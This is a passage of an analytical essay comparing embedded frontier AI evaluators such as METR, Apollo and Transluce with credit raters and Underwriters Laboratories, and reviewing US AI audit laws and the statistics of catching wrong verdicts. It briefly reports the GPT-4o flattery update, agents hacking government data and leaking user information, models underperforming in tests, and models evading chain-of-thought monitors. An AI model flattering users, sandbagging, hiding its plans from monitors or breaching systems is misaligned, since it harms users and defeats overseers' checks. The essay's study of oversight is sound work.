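The report from METR's work at Anthropic lets us see how the terms worked. The team did the work of about two and a half full-time people between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

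Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers catch up. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since data on how a leading company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see it cannot judge whether METR chose the right one. The redacted document is closer to a credit rating than to a scientific paper, because readers get a verdict and the name of the organisation that reached it, without all the evidence behind it. In terms of the reputation condition,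 redaction makes it less likely that anyone would discover a lenient verdict when that verdict rests on the most sensitive facts.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information is much wider, so an evaluator has to trust the company to use it sparingly.

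METR's conclusions appear independent of Anthropic, which gave it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company would rather not hear this from an evaluator, and METR published it while its access was still new.

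It is harder to say whether the estimate of faster progress was good or bad news for Anthropic. It alarmed people who worry that AI will soon build more powerful AI with little human involvement, and some of them called for new regulation, but it might please potential investors. A bond issuer, by contrast, always wants a higher rating. Because the estimate may have helped Anthropic, METR's willingness to publish it is weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

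### Conversations, confirmations and internal models

OpenAI's terms restrict the evaluators' sources as well as their evidence. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the records Apollo can see don't cover that week, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it may not report what the engineer said.

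This rule is fair in one respect, since staff can be mistaken and a company should be able to correct errors about itself. But it also requires Apollo to bring the engineer's remark to the engineer's employer, and staff who know this may say less. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

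Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. This restriction matters because the reason for embedding evaluators was that danger may arise before release. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers. The committee could act on the findings, but the public would not learn what it had read.

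The same committee is the last resort in a dispute. Transluce must first take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and it can go directly to the committee if that fails. This is better than having no appeal, but every stage is within OpenAI's structure. OpenAI can also review and approve the Transluce staff who take part, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but an evaluator that expects to need approval again has a reason not to send anyone OpenAI dislikes.

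Timing also gives the developer some influence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. This delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding about how a company makes decisions, which outsiders can't exploit and which may matter most in the weeks before a release.

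### What Apollo and the critics say

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots because they are voluntary and the partners are credible, but he thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values conversations with staff because they reveal things an evaluator wouldn't know to ask about, such as a document nobody had mentioned.

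OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the main safety claims.

Apollo Research's complaint is the most serious because Apollo is one of the assessors. In September, it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources. By early December, it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).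 Researchers at Nightingale doubt that Apollo will be able to reach a definitive result.

Apollo complained in public about its access a few weeks into a four-month project, which an evaluator anxious to please OpenAI would be unlikely to do. But Apollo also had something to gain, because readers will now blame the access and not Apollo if its reports are inconclusive. Criticising the terms may also be safer than criticising the models. It matters more whether Apollo would publish a damaging finding about OpenAI's training, and its reports are not out yet.

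The pilots also give the assessors the hope of further assessments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller one in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a second assessment by METR. In Frenkel's terms, the first round lets OpenAI learn how each assessor handles awkward findings before deciding how much to show it in the next. Evaluators have good reason to want better access, and one could persuade itself that a mild first report was justified because it would lead to a far more informative second one.

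### What evaluators can do without permission

Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download, it cannot stop outsiders from examining the model. METR's list includes three evaluations with no company involvement, all of downloadable Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. When a company offers a model only through its own service, outsiders can still test it as paying customers, but the company can see who is testing and may close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) describes this danger.

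Users would soon expose a false claim about a released model's safeguards, but they cannot test internal models, training or monitoring, which embedded evaluators exist to study. Evaluators are therefore least independent when they study these subjects, where their work is also hardest to replace.

For those subjects, the main counterweight is publicity. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research negotiated a similar freedom, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain the conditions and limits of its work. This improves on the contracts of 2025, whose terms were themselves confidential. A developer that refuses an important request must now expect readers to hear about it, although a refusal hurts only if customers, investors or governments care.

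Rivalry among the developers also helps. Altman made the September promise after Anthropic had made a similar one, and OpenAI's critics can now compare his promise with Anthropic's terms. METR had already assessed several developers in one exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and approved which of its secrets METR could disclose. Staying out of such an exercise is conspicuous, unlike turning down a private request. With only half a dozen developers, a few participants are enough to make the others' absence embarrassing.

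There are also few evaluators, so they could bargain together. If every credible group refused to work below a common minimum, a developer could not find one that would accept less. The Forum's letter of September 2026 set out such a minimum, which included the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees. Its signatories included Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted a pilot that by its own account gives it much less access than the letter called for.

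## Who relies on the verdict, and what changes when the law requires one?

Bond investors who distrust a rater can punish it by demanding more interest from the issuers that hire it, and issuers care a great deal about interest costs. Chrysler's rose by $38 million a year when S&P and Moody's downgraded $1.1 billion of its debt in February 1991, according to Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), a law professor's critique of the agencies.

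The people whom a frontier AI model could harm most may have bought nothing from its developer. If they distrust an evaluator's report, they have no purchase to cancel and cannot demand a higher interest rate, as a lender could. In the reputation condition, this lowers λ, the share of its business that an evaluator loses after a bad verdict.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of private AI verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product tester whose mark appears on electrical goods. Manufacturers pay UL for its tests, much as issuers pay rating agencies, yet people have trusted the mark for about a century. By the 1990s it appeared on more than six billion new products a year.

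UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it still answered to the insurers. By the early 1920s shoppers were looking for UL's label and manufacturers were designing products to earn it. Partnoy retells the story of a manufacturer who gave four UL engineers expensive watches after a product had passed. The engineers told UL's president, and the manufacturer took the watches back after a stormy meeting.

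Weil argues that manufacturers' fees have not corrupted UL because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it would burn. Buyers want safe products, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. But an AI model that breaks into another company's computers may not harm the customer using the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but a customer who would bear a millionth of it has an expected loss of only $1 a year. If a safer model adds 1 per cent to the price of a $1 million contract, that customer would pay $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1. The customer would still face that loss if everyone else kept using the riskier model.

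The contrast with UL is less sharp than Weil suggests. A faulty heater can burn down the neighbour's flat as well as the buyer's, and manufacturers have reasons beyond attracting shoppers to want the UL mark. Partnoy notes that it helps protect them against lawsuits. UL also had some legal backing, because the American workplace safety regulator once named it and one other organisation as the approved testers for some of its rules, before opening the work to more laboratories in 1988. Still, UL had a good reputation with shoppers, and a frontier AI evaluator has no group quite like them.

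### Buyers, insurers, investors and governments

Businesses that use AI are the largest group that might rely on an evaluator's verdict. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. But a company that screens job applicants with a model mainly wants to know whether the model treats them fairly and keeps their data private. A report on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't cover either question, and the company loses nothing if that report is too lenient. The interests of buyers and bystanders overlap most on computer security, because a company that uses AI agents may also be hacked by someone else's.

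Insurers have a stronger reason to want an accurate verdict, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Some already cover smaller AI losses. Weil, who would make liability insurance compulsory for developers, reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors. But an insurer has little reason to pay for a better estimate of a disaster that would cost far more than it could pay out.

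A developer's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and they share the profits from an early release. They would want to know about a fault that might drive away customers, but they have less reason to worry about a danger that nobody could make the company pay for.

Governments can act for bystanders, so an evaluator's reputation with them could be very valuable, depending on how they use its verdicts. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control. The danger would have to be great enough to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Because the verdict would decide whether the government could step in, a lenient one would be extremely valuable to the developer.

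Voters may be quick to trust AI verifiers. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, the nonprofit that turned the idea of state-approved verifiers (IVOs) into model legislation, 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea, though no state had yet passed a law for approving such bodies. People who favour verifiers before any have done this work resemble the trusting investors in *The Credit Ratings Game*, who took every grade at face value.

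### Letter grades and long reports

American law requires an investment-grade rating from two agencies for some highway project credit, and defines investment grade as "BBB minus, Baa3, bbb minus, BBB (low), or higher". An official can apply that rule without knowing anything about toll roads. State insurance regulators use grades even more mechanically. Under a rule that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted in 2004, an agency's grade for a bond converts directly into the regulators' own classification, which insurers use when calculating their reserves.

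Mennillo and Sinclair, in *A hard nut to crack*, argue that letter grades make a judgement look like a measurement. A rating mixes calculation with opinion, and a page of text would show this better than "AA" does. Investors and regulators still like the grades because a grade makes an uncertain future seem manageable. The agencies also benefit, because they can present a grade as expert knowledge when they sell it and as mere opinion when they are sued.

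An AI evaluation is usually closer to a page of text than to a letter grade. A regulator could not apply METR's "very low but not negligible" verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 the way it applies a BBB- rating, and readers who want to use the verdict have to read the reasons for it. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping findings limited. Each would cover only one version of a system in one kind of use, and an evaluator would be free to conclude that the evidence was insufficient.

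Few officials can judge a long technical report full of qualifications, so lawmakers will probably attach legal consequences to something simpler, such as a certificate or the bare fact that an audit took place. A developer then has a reason to buy the certificate even if the report behind it is worthless.

### How a rule can replace the customers

Partnoy introduced the term "regulatory licence" for this kind of value and explained it with an imaginary company that grades meat. Shoppers cannot easily tell good meat from bad, so they pay a little more for meat the company has approved. The company has to grade honestly, or shoppers will stop paying extra. Then the government announces that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal, which only a few approved companies may award.

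The approved companies can now charge more, because sellers need them and new competitors cannot easily enter. Sellers will come back even to a company that carelessly passes meat padded with fat and filler, because they are paying for permission to sell. The company still needs a good reputation with the government, but it hardly needs one with shoppers.

In the invented case of ordinary corporate bonds, the reputation condition held because a rater gained 1 from leniency but expected to lose 4.86, since it would lose half of a business worth 20 if discovered. Suppose a legal requirement doubles the value of the business to 40, but the rater would lose only 5 per cent of it if discovered. The expected loss falls to 0.97, and honesty no longer pays. If the regulator took away half of the business, as investors used to, the expected loss would be 9.72, twice what it was before the requirement.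 A regulatory licence gives a rater more to lose, so it weakens the rater's honesty only if the regulator is much less willing to act than the customers were.

Manns explains in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (2013) that until 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave official status to agencies the market already accepted as credible, without attaching any serious means of holding them to account. The SEC was relying on investors' trust in the agencies, even though the rules required many investors to rely on agencies it had approved.

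Partnoy's main evidence, nearly a decade before the mortgage crisis, was that the agencies prospered while their ratings became less useful. The agencies often downgraded a borrower only after the bad news was public. Partnoy also compared credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, in two markets. Those in the United States depended on credit ratings, but some in Hong Kong used market measures of risk. Partnoy reasoned that if investors had valued ratings for their information, they should have wanted them in both places. This comparison rests on few examples. A 1995 complaint by Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, may be stronger evidence. He described a "chronic sickness" in the ratings business and blamed regulators' use of ratings, even though that use brought his firm customers.

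Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) used a formal model in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* to show that rules favouring highly rated securities always increase the volume of such securities, but may make ratings either more or less informative. In a 2010 draft, Opp and colleagues showed that if the rules distort the market enough, a rater may stop gathering information and sell inflated grades.

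An example much simpler than their model shows why the size of the legal advantage matters. Suppose half of 100 securities are good, a test costs the rater $2, and investors pay $10 extra for a security they know has passed. The law also gives holders of AAA securities an advantage, and the rater can charge issuers for the full value the grade adds.

| Legal benefit of an AAA grade | Rater's profit if it tests and passes only the good half | Rater's profit if it passes everything untested |
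|---|---|---|
| $2 | $400 | $200 |
| $6 | $600 | $600 |
| $8 | $700 | $800 |

Once the benefit is worth more than $6, the rater earns more by not testing, and the number of AAA securities doubles. Investors in this example know that the grade carries no information, but they pay for the legal benefit anyway. A regulatory licence can therefore make ratings uninformative even if every investor is sophisticated.

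### What happened when Congress removed the rules

Mennillo and Sinclair doubt that regulation explains the agencies' power. Investors used ratings before regulators did, and international banking regulators justified relying on ratings by pointing out that banks already used them widely. An American reform in 2006 increased the number of officially recognised agencies from three to ten, but the big three still dominated the market. If official status had been the main source of the big three's power, the seven newcomers should have taken more of their business.

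Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, came close to testing the theory by requiring federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. Bank regulators went furthest. A bank may still consider a bond's rating, but it must also do its own research and record its other reasons for thinking that the borrower will pay. The SEC had required money market funds, which hold short-term debt, to keep 97 per cent of their securities in the top grade. Under its revised rule, the funds' boards must decide for themselves whether a security presents minimal credit risk.

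Many other references to ratings remained. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) found investment-grade requirements in laws on highways, water projects, railway loans and rural electricity. The Federal Communications Commission wrote a new one in 2016. Section 939A applied only to federal agencies, so it did not cover the NAIC's conversion rule.

Removing the references made little difference at first. Manns found that most new debt still needed a rating in practice. Mennillo and Sinclair cite a 2014 report in which the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, found that private contracts and investment mandates still relied heavily on ratings.

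Critics of the theory can take this as evidence that demand for ratings never depended on the law. Partnoy explains it as "stickiness", meaning that the market had become so used to ratings under the old rules that it could not easily give them up. The evidence fits both explanations, since nobody can observe how the market would have developed without the rules. Either way, lawmakers who make private AI verdicts compulsory should not assume that repealing the requirement later would undo its effects.

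### AI evaluation law in December 2026

California's governor signed an amended version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), differs a great deal from the bill Weil criticised. It omits a provision that would have protected developers from injury lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. Under the final law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit to a recognised standard took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

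Nobody in California has to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until the beginning of 2028 to decide how to approve IVOs and when to suspend them.

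Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit for catastrophic risk every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the law, auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but no public body is responsible for approving them. This appears to leave developers to choose and pay their own auditors. It is unclear how an auditor can be financially independent of a developer that pays it, unless the phrase means only that the auditor must not rely heavily on that income.

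Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Companies can voluntarily submit their AI systems for assessment, and certification will help them in court but won't make them immune.

At the federal level, AI companies signed voluntary commitments in September 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies may have to choose their auditors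 before they know the standards.

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The version introduced in July 2026 would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would create a regulator within the department and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

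| Measure | Who must have an evaluation | Who selects and pays the evaluator | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nobody by law, but six companies have promised to hire auditors | The company | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Apparently the developer | None that Kalkar and colleagues list |
| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody | Normally the company, if it wants an audit | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |
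| Connecticut HB 5222 (law, pilot) | Nobody | Normally the company, from up to five approved IVOs | Certification helps in civil cases |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (proposed) | The largest developers, twice a year | The developer, from federally licensed IVOs | None that Kalkar and colleagues list |

### Which of these would create a regulatory licence?

Bystanders cannot punish a lenient evaluator, so they need a government to do it for them. But once a law requires evaluation, an evaluator may have to satisfy only the government. This danger is greatest when the law makes a favourable verdict very valuable and only a few approved evaluators can give one.

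The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the meat example. It would require the largest developers to use a licensed IVO twice a year, whatever the public thought of the IVO's work, and would let them choose which one to hire. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, removing one of the few penalties for carelessness. The strength of the licence would depend on how the government used the reports. If an IVO's approval could keep the government from blocking a model, it might be worth billions of dollars to the developer, and an IVO known for giving approval easily would have plenty of clients. If officials tested the model themselves, the IVO's opinion would be worth much less.

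Connecticut's pilot would create a small regulatory licence. Only a handful of IVOs could issue the certificate, and the law would give it value in court. That value would be limited, because a certified company could still lose its case. In the example with the 100 securities, the rater kept testing as long as the legal benefit was small.

California's law creates even less of one. The provision on lawsuits covers any audit carried out to a recognised standard, even if the auditor is not an approved IVO or the company did not pass. A company would probably gain more from a favourable report than a critical one, but the injured person's lawyers could use a critical report against the company and would have good reason to look for faults in a lenient one. This scrutiny raises the chance of discovery in the reputation condition. The full immunity in the earlier bill would have given those lawyers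 much less reason to read the report.

The greater risk in California is that other laws will start to refer to the official list of IVOs. The SEC began using ratings from recognised agencies in its rules in 1975, and regulators added many more such references over the following decades. If California's lawmakers one day require an approved IVO's report before a hospital or a school can buy an AI system, the state's approval will be worth far more than it is under SB 813. Much would then depend on how readily the state withdrew it. The law tells the state to consider suspending IVOs for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records and several other failings. It does not specifically mention wrong verdicts, although those could come under a general provision on doubts about an IVO's competence.

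Illinois requires audits but doesn't limit who can perform them. Auditors there should find it harder to charge inflated prices than the rating agencies did, since a developer can hire someone else. But if a developer only needs a completed audit, it may choose the least demanding auditor, and the state can't respond by withdrawing that auditor's approval because auditors don't need approval in the first place.

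The White House Accord creates no regulatory licence, because it is not a law and a favourable audit brings no known legal advantage. The companies have promised the administration they will hire auditors, so the administration is the audience most likely to notice if they don't, but it would have to read the audits to judge their quality.

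## Who can tell that a verdict was wrong, and how soon?

Customers and governments can punish a lenient verdict only if somebody recognises it as lenient. This is fairly easy with ordinary bonds, because credit rating agencies grade thousands of borrowers and anyone can count how many default. AI evaluators judge far fewer models, and the failures they worry about most have never happened. The mortgage crisis also showed that even a very large set of grades can contain much less information than its size suggests.

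### Counting defaults

One default proves little about a rater, so the usual check is to group borrowers by grade and count how many in each group default. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) does this for companies from 1981 to 2024. S&P had grades on 6,815 of them at the start of 2024, and it counted 145 defaults that year.

| Grade at the start of the year | Average share defaulting within the year | Share in the worst year |
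|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 13.84% |
| CCC to C | 26.12% | 49.46% |

The grades are clearly in the right order. S&P measures this with the Gini ratio, which is 100 per cent if every company that defaulted had a lower grade than every company that survived, and about zero if the grades are no better than chance. The ratio has averaged 83 per cent over one year and 69 per cent over seven. It measures only the order of the grades, so investors need default rates like those in the table to check the level of the grades.

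Even this record depends on how S&P defines default and the period it measures. Nearly 60 per cent of the 2024 defaults were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept materially less than it promised. S&P counts these as defaults, but a laxer definition would make the record look better. One-year figures also make a rater that downgrades late look better than it should. Of the companies that defaulted in 2024, 92 per cent had a grade of CCC+ or lower by then, but that didn't help investors who had bought their bonds years earlier at a better grade. S&P compiles the figures itself, but defaults are public, so rivals and economists can recount them.

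A new rater needs many years to build such a record. KBRA, an American rater, assigned its first rating in July 2011 and had assigned 48,123 by the end of 2025. It reported in July 2026 that borrowers it graded below investment grade defaulted nearly 18 times as often over ten years as those it graded investment grade. Only the ratings it assigned before 2016 were at least ten years old by the end of 2025.

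### How many verdicts make a record?

Suppose an investor wants to know whether the bonds a rater calls safe fail 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 independent bonds, the investor should expect about 10 failures at the higher rate and 1 at the lower. If the investor infers the higher rate from five or more failures and the lower rate from fewer, the answer will be wrong about 3 per cent of the time when the true rate is 1 per cent, and 0.4 per cent of the time when it is 0.1 per cent.

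Suppose an evaluator has called ten AI models safe, and a failure is a serious accident of the kind it had judged unlikely. If each model has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that none fails is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, it is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0 per cent. Because a clean record is likely at either rate, someone who initially thought the two rates equally probable would, after ten models without an accident, put the probability of the lower rate at only 52 per cent.

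Each clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of clean results needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is therefore

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

At ten frontier models a year, it would take 33 years to collect 330 clean results. Distinguishing a 0.1 per cent rate from a 0.01 per cent rate would require about 3,300.

An accident is much more informative than the absence of one. Exactly one accident among ten models is about nine times as likely if the accident rate is 1 per cent as if it is 0.1 per cent. An accident can therefore quickly damage an evaluator's record, even though a good record is very hard to establish. The public would learn most from the accident that the evaluation was meant to prevent.

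### A thousand securities and one assumption

These calculations assume that one failure does not make another more likely. Even company bonds do not fully meet this assumption, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Among companies with a B grade, 0.25 per cent defaulted in 2007 and 10.87 per cent in 2009. S&P's averages are still useful because they cover 44 years and several recessions.

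Mortgage securities were much less independent, because nearly all of them depended on house prices not falling across the whole country. As an extreme case, suppose that 1,000 securities all fail if national house prices fall and all pay if they do not, and that the chance of a fall is 1 per cent. The chance that all 1,000 pay is then 99 per cent, whereas it would be almost zero if each security had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. The 1,000 clean results are therefore no more evidence of the rater's accuracy than one clean result would be.

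A standard formula covers the cases in between. If the outcomes of any two securities have a correlation of ρ, then n securities give as precise an estimate of the failure rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 securities are worth about ten. A rater with 1,000 grades on mortgage securities could thus be almost as hard to check as an evaluator with ten AI models.

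Slicing loans into securities also magnified any mistake in the shared assumption. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) describes a pool of 100 independent mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and a slice that pays unless ten or more of them default. That slice has a 2.8 per cent chance of failing. Suppose a bank pools 100 such independent slices and sells a new slice that pays unless ten or more of those fail. The table shows what happens if the true chance of default on each mortgage is 6 per cent instead of 5.

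| | If 5% of mortgages default | If 6% of mortgages default |
|---|---|---|
| Slice of the mortgage pool fails | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Slice of the second pool fails | 0.05% | 25% |

An error of one percentage point makes the second-round slice more than 400 times as likely to fail. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) argue that in real deals, too, modest errors in the inputs were enough to make an AAA security quite likely to default. Because a rater uses the same inputs for many deals, it would make the same error in all of them.

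S&P Global reports that 0.34 per cent of AAA companies have defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49 per cent of AAA structured finance securities, about ten times the rate. Before 2007, however, structured finance's record gave investors little warning. Griffin and Tang (2009) note in a draft of their study of CDO ratings that AAA slices of CDOs had at first been as stable as AAA company bonds. By the end of July 2009, only 37 per cent of the AAA ratings in their sample were intact.

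Verdicts on AI models can share an assumption too. An evaluator might clear thirty models on the assumption that a model performs as well as it can when testers ask it to do something dangerous. If that is false, all thirty verdicts may be wrong. Using several evaluators helps only if their methods differ. If they all rely on reading a model's chain of thought, for example, a model that can plan without writing its plans down could fool them all.

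### Comparing a grade with the rater's own model

Investors can sometimes check a grade without waiting for defaults, by asking whether it follows from the evidence and method that supposedly produced it. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) does this for 916 CDOs, using data from one of the three big raters.

The rater's model estimated how much of a CDO's pool could be lost in a very bad scenario. The rest was the largest share that could justify an AAA grade. According to the 2009 draft, this maximum averaged 63.4 per cent, but the rater rated 75.5 per cent AAA. On a $1 billion CDO, the difference is $121 million of AAA securities that the model did not support.

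The rater exceeded the model's AAA limit by the most for the weakest CDOs. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest limits, the average limit was 42.6 per cent and the rater granted 69.4 per cent. In the fifth with the highest limits, the rater added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs with very different model results ended up with AAA slices of similar size.

A rater may have good reasons to overrule its model, and the big raters said openly that a committee made the final decision. But Griffin and Tang found that the reasons raters usually gave, such as insurance or an experienced manager, explained very little of the difference between the models' results and the final ratings. The CDOs with the largest adjustments also suffered the worst downgrades, when they should have done better than the others if analysts had known something reassuring about them.

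Griffin and Tang also compared the rater's published limit on the default risk of an AAA slice with the limit it used in practice. Until April 2007, 91.2 per cent of AAA CDOs met only the looser limit for AA. New deals then began to meet the published AAA limit, while older deals stayed on the looser one. Griffin and Tang could find no announcement of the change. After correcting for both problems, they concluded that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB grade.

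The study covers one rater, and some factor that Griffin and Tang could not observe may explain part of the adjustments. It is still better evidence of leniency than the defaults. A rater can blame defaults on a housing crash that hardly anyone foresaw, as the president of S&P did before Congress in 2008, but a crash cannot explain why the rater departed from its own standard years earlier. The rater could have made this comparison on the day it graded each deal, but Griffin and Tang's draft did not appear until September 2009, two years after the mass downgrades began.

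Agreement between two raters did not protect investors from a wrong verdict. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a later study of CDOs, found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than AAA slices rated by only one. The two firms often disagreed about how likely the loans were to default together, yet they usually gave AAA grades to the same share of the deal. A rater adjusted its results upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. An investor might have taken the second AAA grade as confirmation of the first when one rater had merely matched the other.

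The same kind of check can work for AI before an accident happens. METR made one when it found that Anthropic's staff survey did not support the company's conclusion about automated research. But outsiders could not check METR's later estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models this way, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What a model can do

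How soon anyone can catch an AI evaluator's mistake depends mainly on what the evaluator claimed. Claims about what a model can do are the easiest to check, because another tester can give the released model the same tasks.

In December 2024, for example, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. It released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch AI, which had created FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, reported that the released model solved about 10 per cent. The results were not strictly comparable, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and Epoch used a different selection of problems. But anyone relying on the higher figure could learn within days of the release that it did not describe the released model.

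Dangerous abilities are harder for outsiders to check. The released model may refuse to help with a biological weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how much it knows, and few of them have access to a version without safeguards. They may also lack the computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running any model. An institute like this may be unable to repeat a test it helped to design.

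Many failed attempts do not confirm that a model cannot do something, because someone may later succeed with better prompts or tools. A single success would refute the claim, so an evaluator who underestimates a model risks embarrassment.

### How a model behaves

Claims about behaviour take longer to check, because a model may behave well in thousands of tests but badly in a situation nobody tested. Users are then likely to find the problem first.

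On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said its tests before release had generally looked good. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for this fault and released the update.

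More serious contradictions came in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues mention a series of breaches in which AI agents hacked into government data, swarmed into outside software repositories and leaked users' information. Any evaluator that had vouched for those agents' good behaviour would have had to account for its verdict.

Heavy use exposes rare faults that testers are likely to miss. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. An evaluator who runs 2,000 conversations has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Somebody still has to notice the fault, however. Flattery is obvious to anyone who reads the answers, but a user whom the model has deceived has no reason to complain.

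### Whether a catastrophe is unlikely

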